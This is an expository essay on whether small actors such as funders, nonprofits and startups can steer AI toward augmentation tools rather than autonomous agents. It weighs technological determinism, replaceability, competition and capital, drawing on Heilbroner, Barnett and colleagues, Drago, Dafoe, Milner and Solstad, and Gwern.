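# Technological determinism and replaceability: the case that small actors cannot steer AI, and the replies

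## What niche steering is, and the argument against it in outline

Niche steering is an attempt by an actor with a tiny share of the AI field's money to change what kind of AI people build or use. The actor may be a charitable funder, a nonprofit, a research group or a young company. No actor this small can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day. Many of those active in 2025 and 2026 want more AI that strengthens human judgement and less that does people's work without them. Sceptics argue that money, competition and the way engineers train AI determine its direction, and that nobody so small can change it.

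### Models, tools and agents

Most current AI products are built on a general model, a single large neural network that can write, translate, program and answer questions without a separate design for each task. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Small actors usually rent access to such a model, but some use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter.

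In training, the network first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Laboratories then add reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the model's behaviour depends heavily on where the score comes from. Engineers call a reward verifiable if a program can compute it by checking an answer, for instance by running a piece of software against a set of tests. But a person has to judge, perhaps weeks later, whether a manager made a wiser decision after talking with the model.

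An augmentation tool helps a person do a task while the person stays in charge of it, as when a lawyer asks a model to find the weak clauses in her draft. An autonomous agent carries out a multi-step task with little or no human involvement. A firm uses one if it hands a whole negotiation to software and reads only the signed contract. One general model can serve as both, and the line between them is sometimes blurred. For example, the essayist Gwern, in *guardian angel*, describes an AI that learns to produce what its user would have produced, at higher quality. It involves a good deal of autonomy, but the user stays in charge, deciding what is worth doing and sending out many agents to do it, much as a chief executive directs a company.

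### What small actors do

The company Workshop Labs is building AI models that are each controlled by one person. Its co-founder Luke Drago writes in *Technocalvinism* that the company would take copies of a powerful model, train each on one person's data and fit it to that person's values. People do their jobs well largely because of know-how they never wrote down and knowledge of local circumstances. A model with access to both might do some tasks better than a standard one. Since the user alone would control the model, the user would receive the income it generates.

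Other small actors pay people to develop prototypes. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Fellows were to plan and prototype AI tools that help people understand complicated situations and act together, then present the results to possible funders. The foundation said that good enough tools might steer the world away from a future in which humans matter less and less. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, several of the 2025 projects have continued, some with the foundation's support.

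Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes such tools in concrete terms. In one sketch, a user types a question about the future, as into a search engine, and gets a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. Another tool shows a large group where its members agree and disagree, so that they can reach a decision everyone can accept. A third lets a reader check where a claim came from and how well it stands up to scrutiny. Forethought published the sketches partly to encourage others to build the tools. Some people are already building such tools. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* includes Hydrangea, which labels social media claims that differ from their sources. Manifund co-organises Surplus, a three-month incubator that gives seed money to software startups and has tools for thinking and coordination among its preferred categories.

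A company can share this aim without being a small actor. Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, also wants AI that works alongside people, and her company, Thinking Machines, describes its mission in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". But Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) reports that she raised $2 billion in less than a year. That would fund at least 40,000 of the Future of Life Foundation's stipends.

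### The sceptical case in five premises

Sceptics seldom set out their case in steps. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), for example, make several of the points below together in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for the automation company Mechanize. The case has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Physics and incentives fix which technologies come. Every invention depends on earlier ones. Once the parts exist and somebody stands to gain by combining them, somebody will, whatever other people would prefer.
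2. Capital and competition favour autonomy. A tool needs a person beside it, so the supply of people limits how much work it can do, while a buyer can run as many copies of an agent as the budget allows. Investors therefore expect more from agents, and a company that holds back on principle loses customers to one that does not.
3. Training signals for autonomous work are cheaper. A program can check in seconds whether software passes its tests. Finding out whether someone understands her situation better after an hour with a tool takes other people's time and judgement.
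4. General methods overtake specialised tools. A small team spends two years on a careful forecasting assistant, and then the next general model does the job as well from a one-line request.
5. Whatever survives would have come from others soon. If a tool is useful enough to last, its usefulness would have drawn in another builder before long.

Therefore small actors have no lasting effect on the direction of AI.

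In this argument, any project by a small actor either loses its place or keeps it. Premises 2, 3 and 4 give reasons to expect the loss. For projects that keep their place, premise 5 credits the result to whoever would have come next. Premise 1 underlies both cases. Its strongest version would be enough on its own, because if no choice alters the course of technology, then a small actor's choice does not either.

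The argument is loose in two places. First, premises 2, 3 and 4 concern what the market and the training methods favour, but a favoured product need not drive out every other. Motor cars took over most of the road, and people still ride bicycles. To conclude that augmentation tools will disappear, or shrink until they no longer matter, a sceptic has to add that agents take the customers, engineers or money those tools depend on. Second, premise 5 doesn't specify how long "soon" is. If "soon" stretches far enough, the premise covers both a tool that would otherwise have come six months later and one that would have come fifteen years later, but hardly anyone would say that bringing a tool forward by fifteen years has no effect.

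### Three claims that sound alike

"Small actors cannot steer AI" can mean that nobody can change AI's direction, that somebody can but this particular actor is not needed, or that the actor can change something but the change will not last. People shift between these meanings, often within a paragraph, which hides large differences in what each would imply.

The claim that nobody can change the direction is a claim of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology follows a course that people's choices hardly alter and that shapes society. It rests on premise 1 and applies to actors of any size. If it is true, a government or a frontier laboratory is as unable to change the direction as a nonprofit with four employees, and the sensible response is to prepare for what is coming.

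The claim that the actor is not needed is about replaceability, the degree to which others would have made the same contribution. It rests on premise 5. On this view, the direction can and does change, but the change doesn't depend on this actor. A funder who believes this about a project should be relieved as well as disappointed, because the goal will be reached anyway and the money can go to something else.

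The claim that the change will not last draws on premises 2, 3 and 4. A small actor makes a contribution that perhaps no one else would have made, and then a stronger or cheaper rival outcompetes it. This is the bad case for anyone who cared about the goal, because the goal is lost. Unlike determinism, it allows that an actor with other means, such as the power to change the rules of the market, could have saved the work.

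The last two claims are easy to confuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. Suppose a nonprofit releases a deliberation tool for town councils, and we measure its benefit in years of use. If the tool is replaceable, another group would have released an equally good one half a year later. Councils stop using such tools ten years after the nonprofit's release, so they get 10 years of use with the nonprofit's work and 9.5 without it, and the impact is half a year. If the tool is outcompeted, nobody else would have built it, but an agent that drafts the councils' decisions displaces it after half a year. Councils get half a year of use with the nonprofit's work and none without it, so the impact is again half a year. An evaluator who looked only at impact would rate the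 two projects equally, even though councils have such a tool for ten years in the first case and for half a year in the second.

It is also hard to hold both claims at full strength about the same project. Other builders have little reason to supply a tool that agents will drive off the market, and if many builders are eager to supply it, there is presumably a market that can keep it alive. A sceptic can consistently say that some projects are replaceable and others will be outcompeted, or that one builder after another will make the tool and lose to the same rival. But the sceptic cannot use either claim to answer doubts about the other.

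### Whether, when and in what form

An actor can change whether something gets built, when it gets built, or what form it takes. For a tool that traces claims back to their sources, whether it ever exists is probably the hardest of these to influence, because many people can have the idea and the parts are available to anyone. Timing matters because a tool that arrives before a contested election serves a different purpose from one that arrives after it. The tool's form includes who controls it, whether outsiders can inspect it, and whether it runs on the reader's own machine or inside a platform that chooses which claims to flag.

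Most of the small actors described above try to influence when a technology arrives or what form it takes. The Future of Life Foundation wanted its tools ready for the period in which people have to make decisions about advanced AI. Workshop Labs assumes that powerful models will exist and tries to determine who owns them. Drago accepts that inventions build on one another and that several people often reach the same one at about the same time. He argues that cyberdefence cannot come before computer networks, but that tools of defence need not come after tools of attack. People who foresee a harm can therefore build the remedy first, a strategy known as differential technological development. Barnett and colleagues leave much less room for steering, since they expect roughly the same technologies to arrive in roughly the same order and manner whatever anyone chooses.

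The form a technology takes also complicates replaceability. Suppose others would soon have built a tool that traces claims, but theirs would have served advertisers. That would have been a different contribution, and a funder who cared about the difference should not count the goal as reached.

### Where the replies strike

Drago's argument about order counts against premise 1. He answers premise 2 with the idea of a countermarket, in which the many people threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them in work. He adds that individual customers outnumber the firms that want to automate their staff, so makers of augmentation tools could learn from more users and cut their costs faster. Thinking Machines objects to premise 4 on the grounds that the knowledge of a chef or a shopkeeper is local, keeps changing and is mostly unwritten, so a general model trained in one place lacks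 it, however capable it is.

Regulation and public procurement also apply to premise 2. Keeping people in charge puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only while its rivals are allowed to do without them. A law or purchasing standard that requires human control binds all of them at once, and a small group can sometimes draft one. The reply about talent is aimed mainly at premise 5, because others cannot step in quickly when only a few people can do the work. It also applies to premise 2, because, according to Drago, capital does not reliably turn into AI progress while skilled researchers are this scarce. Open-weight models weaken premise 4, since a team that builds on one can swap in a better model when it appears and so gain from general progress. They also spare a small actor the cost of training a model from scratch.

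Two further replies challenge the conclusion but not the premises. People who argue from timing can grant that others would soon have done the same work. They hold that a short head start may still be worth a great deal if it falls within a critical period, a limited span of time in which having a capability matters far more than having it later. Defenders of hits-based funding, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will pay for them all, can accept that the whole argument is true of the typical project. Even if it holds for 95 projects in a hundred, they can reply that the other five may justify funding them all.

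Premise 3 gets the least attention in these replies, perhaps because answering it would require engineering. The answer would need a cheap and trustworthy way to score how well a model helps its user. Thinking Machines does treat this as a technical problem, and names choosing what to measure and optimise as one of the main difficulties.

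## Technological determinism: what is claimed, and how strongly

Premise 1 of the sceptical case holds that physics and incentives determine which technologies are developed. It is one of several determinist claims, some much stronger than others. Hardly anyone disputes that people had to learn to grind lenses before they could make a telescope, but many reject the stronger claim that human choices make no difference to what comes next. Determinist claims also differ in subject. Some are about whether technology follows a course of its own, and others are about whether it shapes the society that uses it. A person can accept one kind and reject the other.

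### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) treated the two questions separately. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist.

Heilbroner thought that technology advances through a fixed sequence of stages, so the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and nuclear power after electricity. His evidence was that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that technology makes no great leaps (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can say roughly what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He thought this evidence made the idea plausible but did not prove it.

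He gave two reasons for the sequence. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, or build what their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. A useful engine needs large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

The sequence applies only to societies that want productive technology. Heilbroner also thought that the rewards a society offers influence where technology advances. For example, inventors in France, and later independently in England, introduced a system of interchangeable parts, but it failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild tradition obstructed it.

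Heilbroner's answer to the second question was a qualified yes. Factory machinery needs workers who come to one place at fixed hours, and managers to coordinate them, but it does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist although its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner therefore thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

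### What does the determining

Bruce Bimber's article "Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism" (1990) classifies determinist claims by what is supposed to do the determining. StudySmart's study notes, *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism*, list his three categories as normative, nomological and unintended-consequences accounts.

On a normative account, technology comes to rule a society that ranks efficiency or productivity above its political and ethical norms. On a nomological (law-like) account, the laws of nature drive technology, and technology changes how people live, whatever their norms. On an unintended-consequences account, people choose their technologies but cannot foresee or control all the effects.

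These accounts differ on how far people can steer technology. If shared goals drive it, people can change its course by changing their goals, though perhaps only if many do so at once. They can't if the laws of nature drive it. Unintended consequences don't imply a fixed course, but they still make steering hard. For example, a nonprofit might release a tool for checking arguments, only for propagandists to use it to improve theirs.

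Barnett and colleagues appeal to both physical constraints and economic incentives. The physical constraints fit the nomological account. The incentives are harder to classify, because a firm's reason to automate depends partly on taxes, laws and what customers will accept, all of which people can change. Barnett and colleagues call the incentives unavoidable, but to defend this they must also claim that whoever resists them will lose to someone who does not.

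The table puts four claims about the course of technology in order, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every invention has prerequisites. | Which of the possible inventions people make, and when |
| Societies that pursue productive technology pass through roughly the same stages (Heilbroner). | How fast they go, where they apply the technology, and who owns it |
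| Somebody will build any technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. | Delay, rules on use, design, and every technology without such an advantage |
| Humanity will develop the same technologies in the same order and manner, whatever anyone chooses. | Small differences in timing and detail |

Barnett and colleagues begin with the strongest claim, but when they discuss bans and weapons, they defend the claim about overwhelming advantages instead. Much of their evidence supports only the claims above that one in the table.

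### Scale, and the difference from fatalism

How deterministic technology looks depends partly on the scale at which historians study it. Those who follow one machine over a few years often find engineers, customers and officials arguing over its design, and may conclude that it could easily have turned out otherwise. That can be true even though historians who compare continents over thousands of years find that farming, cities and writing appeared again and again.

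Whether societies appear to have converged on a technology also depends on how broadly we describe it. Barnett and colleagues note that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. The four civilisations converged on one technology if we describe all of this as writing, but produced four different ones if we describe it by material. Someone who wants to find convergence can nearly always do so by using a broader description.

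Niche steering concerns one kind of product over a few years, with perhaps a few thousand users, so evidence from whole civilisations bears on it only indirectly. A determinist can answer that small-scale choices make no lasting difference, because economic and military competition removes whatever works less well. How strongly determinism holds would then depend on how intense the competition is, which varies between periods and industries.

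Determinism is also different from fatalism. A fatalist about an exam thinks the student will pass or fail however much she studies, while a determinist thinks the result follows from causes, including her studying. Barnett and colleagues sound like fatalists when they write that the outcome will come regardless of what people choose now. But they also think people can hasten full automation, and they end their essay by recruiting engineers to help, so they are fatalists about whether it will happen but not about when.

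Drago finds it inconsistent to recruit people to a cause one calls inevitable. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled. According to Drago, someone who truly believed a cause was inevitable would have no need to work for it. This isn't quite right, since a person may want an inevitable thing to come sooner. But anyone who gives that answer accepts that effort can affect how soon a technology arrives.

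### The tree of inventions

Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that technologies form a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design. They say new inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. One of their examples is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in 2023. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020.

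Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to chart the real tree of technologies, a project he describes in the magazine Asterisk. His chart runs from stone tools to robotaxis and shows more than 1,700 connections among some 1,550 technologies. Many of the connections are unexpected. For example, the Colt revolver probably inspired the movie camera of 1891 indirectly, through an astronomer who used a revolving mechanism to photograph Venus crossing the sun. The chart is far from complete, with barely more than one recorded connection per technology, but it supports the claim that inventions descend from earlier ones.

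History gives less support to the claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. An hourglass needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe. Older hourglasses may have been lost, and a determinist can add that few people had a reason to make one because water clocks already did the job. That is a fair answer, but it shifts the explanation from prerequisites to demand. Unmanned aircraft also show the role of demand, in this case with an invention that came quickly. British and American experimenters were flying them by remote control during the First World War, little more than a decade after the Wright brothers' first flight.

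Whether an invention takes two years or 1,300 therefore seems to depend heavily on how much people want it and what they will pay. The incentives in premise 1 matter more than the physics. Fortier-Dubois also doubts that anyone can use the tree to predict the next big technology, whereas Heilbroner thought technology was broadly predictable.

### Isolated societies

Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately into much the same camera-like design, and conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

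Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which the Aztecs put on children's toys but did not use for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. His other examples include a Greek machine of the second century BC for tracking the heavens, whose complexity nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, which people lost the ability to make for nearly two millennia.

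He argues that the lack of wheeled carts in Mesoamerica shows either that civilisations choose which technologies to prioritise or that they sometimes fail to develop the best one. A determinist can reply that carts were not the best technology there, because they would have saved less labour than in Spain. To judge that reply, we would need to know how much labour a handcart would have saved on Mesoamerican roads, and neither side says.

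A determinist can also answer that late adoption still counts. Mexico City is full of cars today, and states eventually spread almost everywhere. Drago objects that spreading an existing technology is different from inventing it. Europeans brought their wheeled vehicles with them, so their arrival shows what happens when societies meet, not what the Aztecs would have done alone. This seems right about the Aztecs, but the determinist has a better case with AI, because modern societies are in constant contact and a product that succeeds in one country soon reaches the others.

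Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected cases in which premodern societies took unusual paths. Polynesian sailors navigated with charts made of sticks, and the city of Cahokia in North America had a complex, hierarchical society but no writing. In *No True Scotland* he defends using such cases as evidence. He thinks determinists are tempted to say that these societies were not true technological civilisations, but this can make the argument circular. If a society counts as a civilisation only once it has stone monuments and a standing army, then all civilisations have them by definition.

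The surviving evidence also makes convergence look stronger than it was. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down. Because stone outlasts wood, it would be unsurprising if most of the societies we remember had built monuments in stone, even if many others had built theirs in wood.

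The determinist's best reply comes from Heilbroner's later work, which Maas quotes. Heilbroner thought technical change was more contingent before capitalism, because no market pushed inventors and buyers in a common direction. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier choices mattered depends on whether the cause was cheap coal, printing or a culture of improvement, so nobody can yet say which ones were dead ends. But he accepts that we can learn more about our own society from recent ones.

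Heilbroner's reply may well be correct, but it creates a problem for Barnett and colleagues. If we can learn little about technology under capitalism from premodern societies, we can also learn little about it from the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Determinists would then have to base their case on modern markets.

### Bans, bombs and clones

Barnett and colleagues also argue that attempts to control technology fail. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread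 over the internet.

In each of these cases, a state tried to contain something that already existed. A small actor who builds an augmentation tool is adding an option, so the failure of bans is weak evidence about its chances. The encryption case is even somewhat encouraging, because the people spreading the software were far weaker than the government that opposed them. The choice of cases also matters, because Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after developing it. He describes the list as preliminary, and many cases need further study, so we can't yet use it to estimate how often restraint succeeds. But it does suggest that three failures are too few to settle the matter.

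Barnett and colleagues accept that heavy regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States. They argue that a country can give up reactors cheaply because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They conclude that people will not forgo a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

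People have been able to steer even nuclear weapons to some extent. The world has far fewer of them than at the Cold War peak, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Determinists can correctly reply that the weapons still exist and that several states keep them ready, but the technology's continued existence does not settle how many weapons states keep or whether they use them.

Drago points out that the claim narrows over the course of the argument. At first, technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but by the end only those with a decisive advantage are inevitable. He adds that people have a choice about energy, the example meant to show where choice is possible, because people created that choice. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but governments and investors paid for it anyway, and its costs fell until it could.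 So the substitutes that make a technology easy to give up may themselves be the result of steering.

Barnett and colleagues' rule implies that people can restrain autonomous agents if augmentation tools, which keep a person in charge, work about as well for nearly the same price. They deny that the tools will, since human effort limits what a tool can do. The dispute therefore depends on how well each kind of AI performs and what it costs, which we cannot learn from the history of printing and nuclear weapons.

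Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they treat it as a matter of time. Cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. In their view, its absence so far is weak evidence about technologies that bring immediate benefits.

Drago charges that this way of arguing makes the position unfalsifiable. If people build a technology, the determinist can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, that the advantage was too small or came too slowly. The charge seems too harsh for cloning, because we can know that a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other without waiting to see whether countries adopt cloning. It has more force for the wheel, because a determinist who says that carts offered the Aztecs little advantage may be relying on the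 fact that the Aztecs did not use them.

A determinist could answer the charge by committing to numbers in advance, which would make the claim testable. For example, they might predict that if a technology would raise a country's output by a tenth within ten years, at least one large country will adopt it within twenty years of its becoming feasible. Barnett and colleagues offer no such threshold, and until someone does, "overwhelming" can be interpreted to fit any outcome.

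### Decisive moments and collective agency

Another objection is that a few moments in history have mattered far more than the rest. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed launching a nuclear torpedo from a submarine under depth-charge attack. If either man had decided otherwise, nuclear war might have followed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that choices don't affect the course of civilisation.

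Barnett and colleagues claim determinism only as a first approximation, so they could treat such moments as rare exceptions. They could also say that both men preserved the existing course rather than redirecting technology. The underlying disagreement is whether small differences grow or fade. If they grow, a few surprises each century are enough to send history down very different paths. If competition keeps pulling societies back towards whatever works best, most surprises leave little trace after a few decades. Near misses with nuclear war can't settle this, because a large enough war would destroy the competition.

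Such moments are also hard for a funder to use. Nobody put Petrov on duty because he would doubt the computer. A small actor can at most guess where such decisions may arise and try to ensure that the people making them have good tools and sound judgement.

Determinists may also be wrong to assume that humanity will always be as bad at coordinating as it is now. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, but people, unlike a stream, can learn to plan. They can set up institutions, sign treaties and build better ways of making decisions together. Heilbroner similarly regarded determinism as a problem of a particular epoch, in which market forces had set technical change loose while the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. He wrote that it would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

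Some of the tools that small actors build, such as those that help large groups find agreement, are meant to improve a civilisation's ability to steer its technology deliberately. That ability might take a century or more to develop, and advanced AI may leave only a decade or two. But a small actor might not need to achieve that much. A tool that helped two governments reach one agreement they would otherwise have missed could matter quite a lot.

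### If only the weaker claim holds

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, but they think people cannot forgo it entirely. They also argue briefly that delaying full automation would be a mistake because it would postpone medical cures and material abundance. They would not need to argue against delay if nobody could cause it.

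Suppose that agents will do nearly all paid work by 2050 whatever happens. Good forecasting tools could still arrive in 2028 or in 2038, the law could still require a human judge to decide criminal cases or not, and the agents could still answer to millions of separate users or to three companies. Influence over outcomes like these may be all a small actor needs. Workshop Labs and the Future of Life Foundation, for example, can pursue their projects without stopping anyone from building autonomous agents.

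Someone who predicted that Canada, Australia and India would all become independent of Britain would have been right, but would have left out most of what mattered to the people living there. Britain was probably too small to hold its distant territories for ever. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India partition displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

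Drago gives a reason why the timing could also affect the outcome. Ordinary people have a lot of buying power today, so there is a market for tools that help them. If automation takes away enough of their income first, that market shrinks. Augmentation tools might then end up like nuclear power, which was once feasible and is now too expensive compared with the alternatives. Barnett and colleagues would presumably answer that agents will win in the long run anyway. But if Drago is right, a delay of a few years could decide whether the tools ever get cheap enough to compete.

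The weaker claim leaves room for steering, but none of this shows that a small actor can do it. States were behind nearly all the successful steering in these examples, from the American government's support for interchangeable parts to the regulation of nuclear power and the subsidies for renewables. Drago's other main example is the moon landing, and he says that steering of this kind takes a lot of capital. His closest example to a small actor is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, but by his account its donors gave it a billion dollars. An actor with a few million has to persuade a state to act or find cheap work that competitors will not soon undo.

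## Competition and capital as the forces that fix direction

The more competitors gain by working differently from a small actor, the sooner they undo its work. Even if physics does not fix the order of inventions, a determinist can still argue that people who choose a less effective technology will lose customers, money or territory to people who choose a more effective one. Premise 2 of the sceptical case applies this argument to AI and assumes that autonomous agents are the more effective technology.

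### Through the open door

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied technological determinism as an academic. He proposed a mechanism for it called military-economic adaptationism, which he described in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to use what a technology makes possible, in reply to an old objection that technology creates options but doesn't force anyone to take them.

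Every group is at first free to ignore a new technology. Then one group uses it to become richer or stronger, and draws on those gains to win customers, land or influence from its neighbours. The neighbours must adopt the technology too or carry on with fewer resources. Eventually nearly everyone left uses it, including people who would have preferred that nobody did.

Competition can shape technology even if few groups go bankrupt or lose a war, because people anticipate it. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. A company's board may adopt AI agents because it expects its rivals to, so a mistaken expectation can also spread the technology, at least for a while.

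Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa rulers, who governed for up to 250 years. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, though some historians think Japan kept more of its guns than this suggests. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. The old order collapsed within about 15 years, and Japan sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. In Dafoe's view, the Japanese could choose their own way of life only as long as the West left them alone.

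Competition eventually settled the outcome, but it took about two centuries, partly because the sea made Japan hard to invade. Choices made in Japan still affected life there in 1700. Dafoe accepts that military competition is weaker than it used to be, but he thinks it still matters.

### Competition between states since 1820

If Dafoe is right, technology should spread faster when competition is fiercer. Milner and Solstad tested this on states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They gathered data on the use of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, and calculated how fast the number of units per person rose each year. They stopped counting a technology once it became outdated, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after it had telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

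They then measured how far a few states dominated the world, using each state's share of population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. They reason that when these resources are spread more evenly, a government is more likely to face a challenge from abroad, and so has more reason to overrule domestic industries that want to keep a new technology out.

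In about 82,500 observations, technologies spread by 4.26% a year when the concentration of power was average and by 5.6% when it was one standard deviation lower. At the higher rate, use doubles in about 13 years instead of 17. The link was about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to protect a country. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. They acknowledge that this establishes the order of events but does not prove causation.

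Sweden is an example of this pressure. For more than 25 years its parliament had refused to fund railways, and private attempts had failed. People had long known that railways could move troops, but after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, supporters of public funding compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to invest. By the early 1870s, almost 15% of government revenue went into building railways.

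These findings support Dafoe's mechanism, but they concern how fast states adopted technologies, not which technologies people developed. Milner and Solstad chose technologies that many countries had used, so their data exclude any that competition eliminated early. They found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for the same 20 technologies. Their main model also explains only about 9% of the variation between individual countries, technologies and years. Competition between states seems to have been a real force, but a great deal also depended on other causes.

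### Why agents might beat tools

Dafoe's mechanism does not determine which kind of AI gives its users the advantage. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents do, because they are worth more and learn better. The essay uses "tool" to mean an AI that only gives answers and leaves people to act on them. This category is narrower than augmentation tools, which may act as long as a person stays in charge.

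People usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it. A driver who asks for a route wants to arrive, and would presumably be happy not to drive. Human workers are also slow. Suppose a bank takes an hour to decide on a loan, with software analysing the application for half of that time and an employee reviewing it for the other half. If the software becomes ten times faster, the decision takes 33 minutes, and the employee's review keeps it from ever taking less than 30, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. Removing the employee would have made the original process twice as fast, but it would now make the process eleven times as fast, cutting the decision from 33 minutes to three.

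Gwern illustrates this with a form of chess in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, decided more and more games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to work in which people disagree about what counts as a good result.

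Gwern argues that agents have an advantage in learning because they can seek out the experience they need. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a program that only studies recordings of its movements has almost no successes to learn from. An agent controlling the arm can try its best guess and adjust. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human players' moves and then became better than any human by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should match or beat a tool at everything.

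This second argument is about training more than use. A program that learned Go by playing against itself can still advise a human player who decides on every move. Likewise, small companies can build augmentation tools on a general model that learned by acting. The argument from speed is a bigger problem for these companies because it applies whenever a person has to approve what the software does. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

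Barnett and colleagues make the economic argument by comparing a cleaner who is given better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, with a robot that does the whole job. Even with better equipment, somebody has to be in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think this applies to virtually every job.

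The comparison ignores price, since a hotel will keep its cleaners as long as robots cost more. Barnett and colleagues also accept that AI will assist workers in the short run because its abilities are limited. The example also relies on a task that hardly anyone wants to take part in. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may want help understanding the choice but still want to make it themselves. Fully automating work of that kind would remove part of what the customer is paying for.

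### How much time selection leaves

Even if agents win in the long run, a small actor still needs to know how long that will take, which depends on how large an advantage agents give the firms that use them. In a hypothetical market, firms that use agents start with 10% of sales, and firms that use tools have the rest. The ratio of the agent users' sales to the tool users' sales then rises by 20% each year.

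The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so it has to rise ninefold before the two groups are equal. If the agent users grow 20% faster, this takes about 12 years, because 1.2^12 is about 9. If they grow 100% faster, the ratio doubles every year and the groups are equal in just over 3 years. In general, for a yearly advantage *a*, the number of years needed is log 9 divided by log (1 + *a*).

| Agent users' advantage per year | Years until they have half the market | Years until they have 90% |
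|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 12 | 24 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Agents win in every row, but the time to parity depends on the size of their advantage. A company that needs two years to build a good tool would have about ten years before parity if the advantage is 20%, but little more than one if it is 100%. Anything that lowers the advantage from 100% to 20%, such as a law that binds every competitor, would give the company nine more years.

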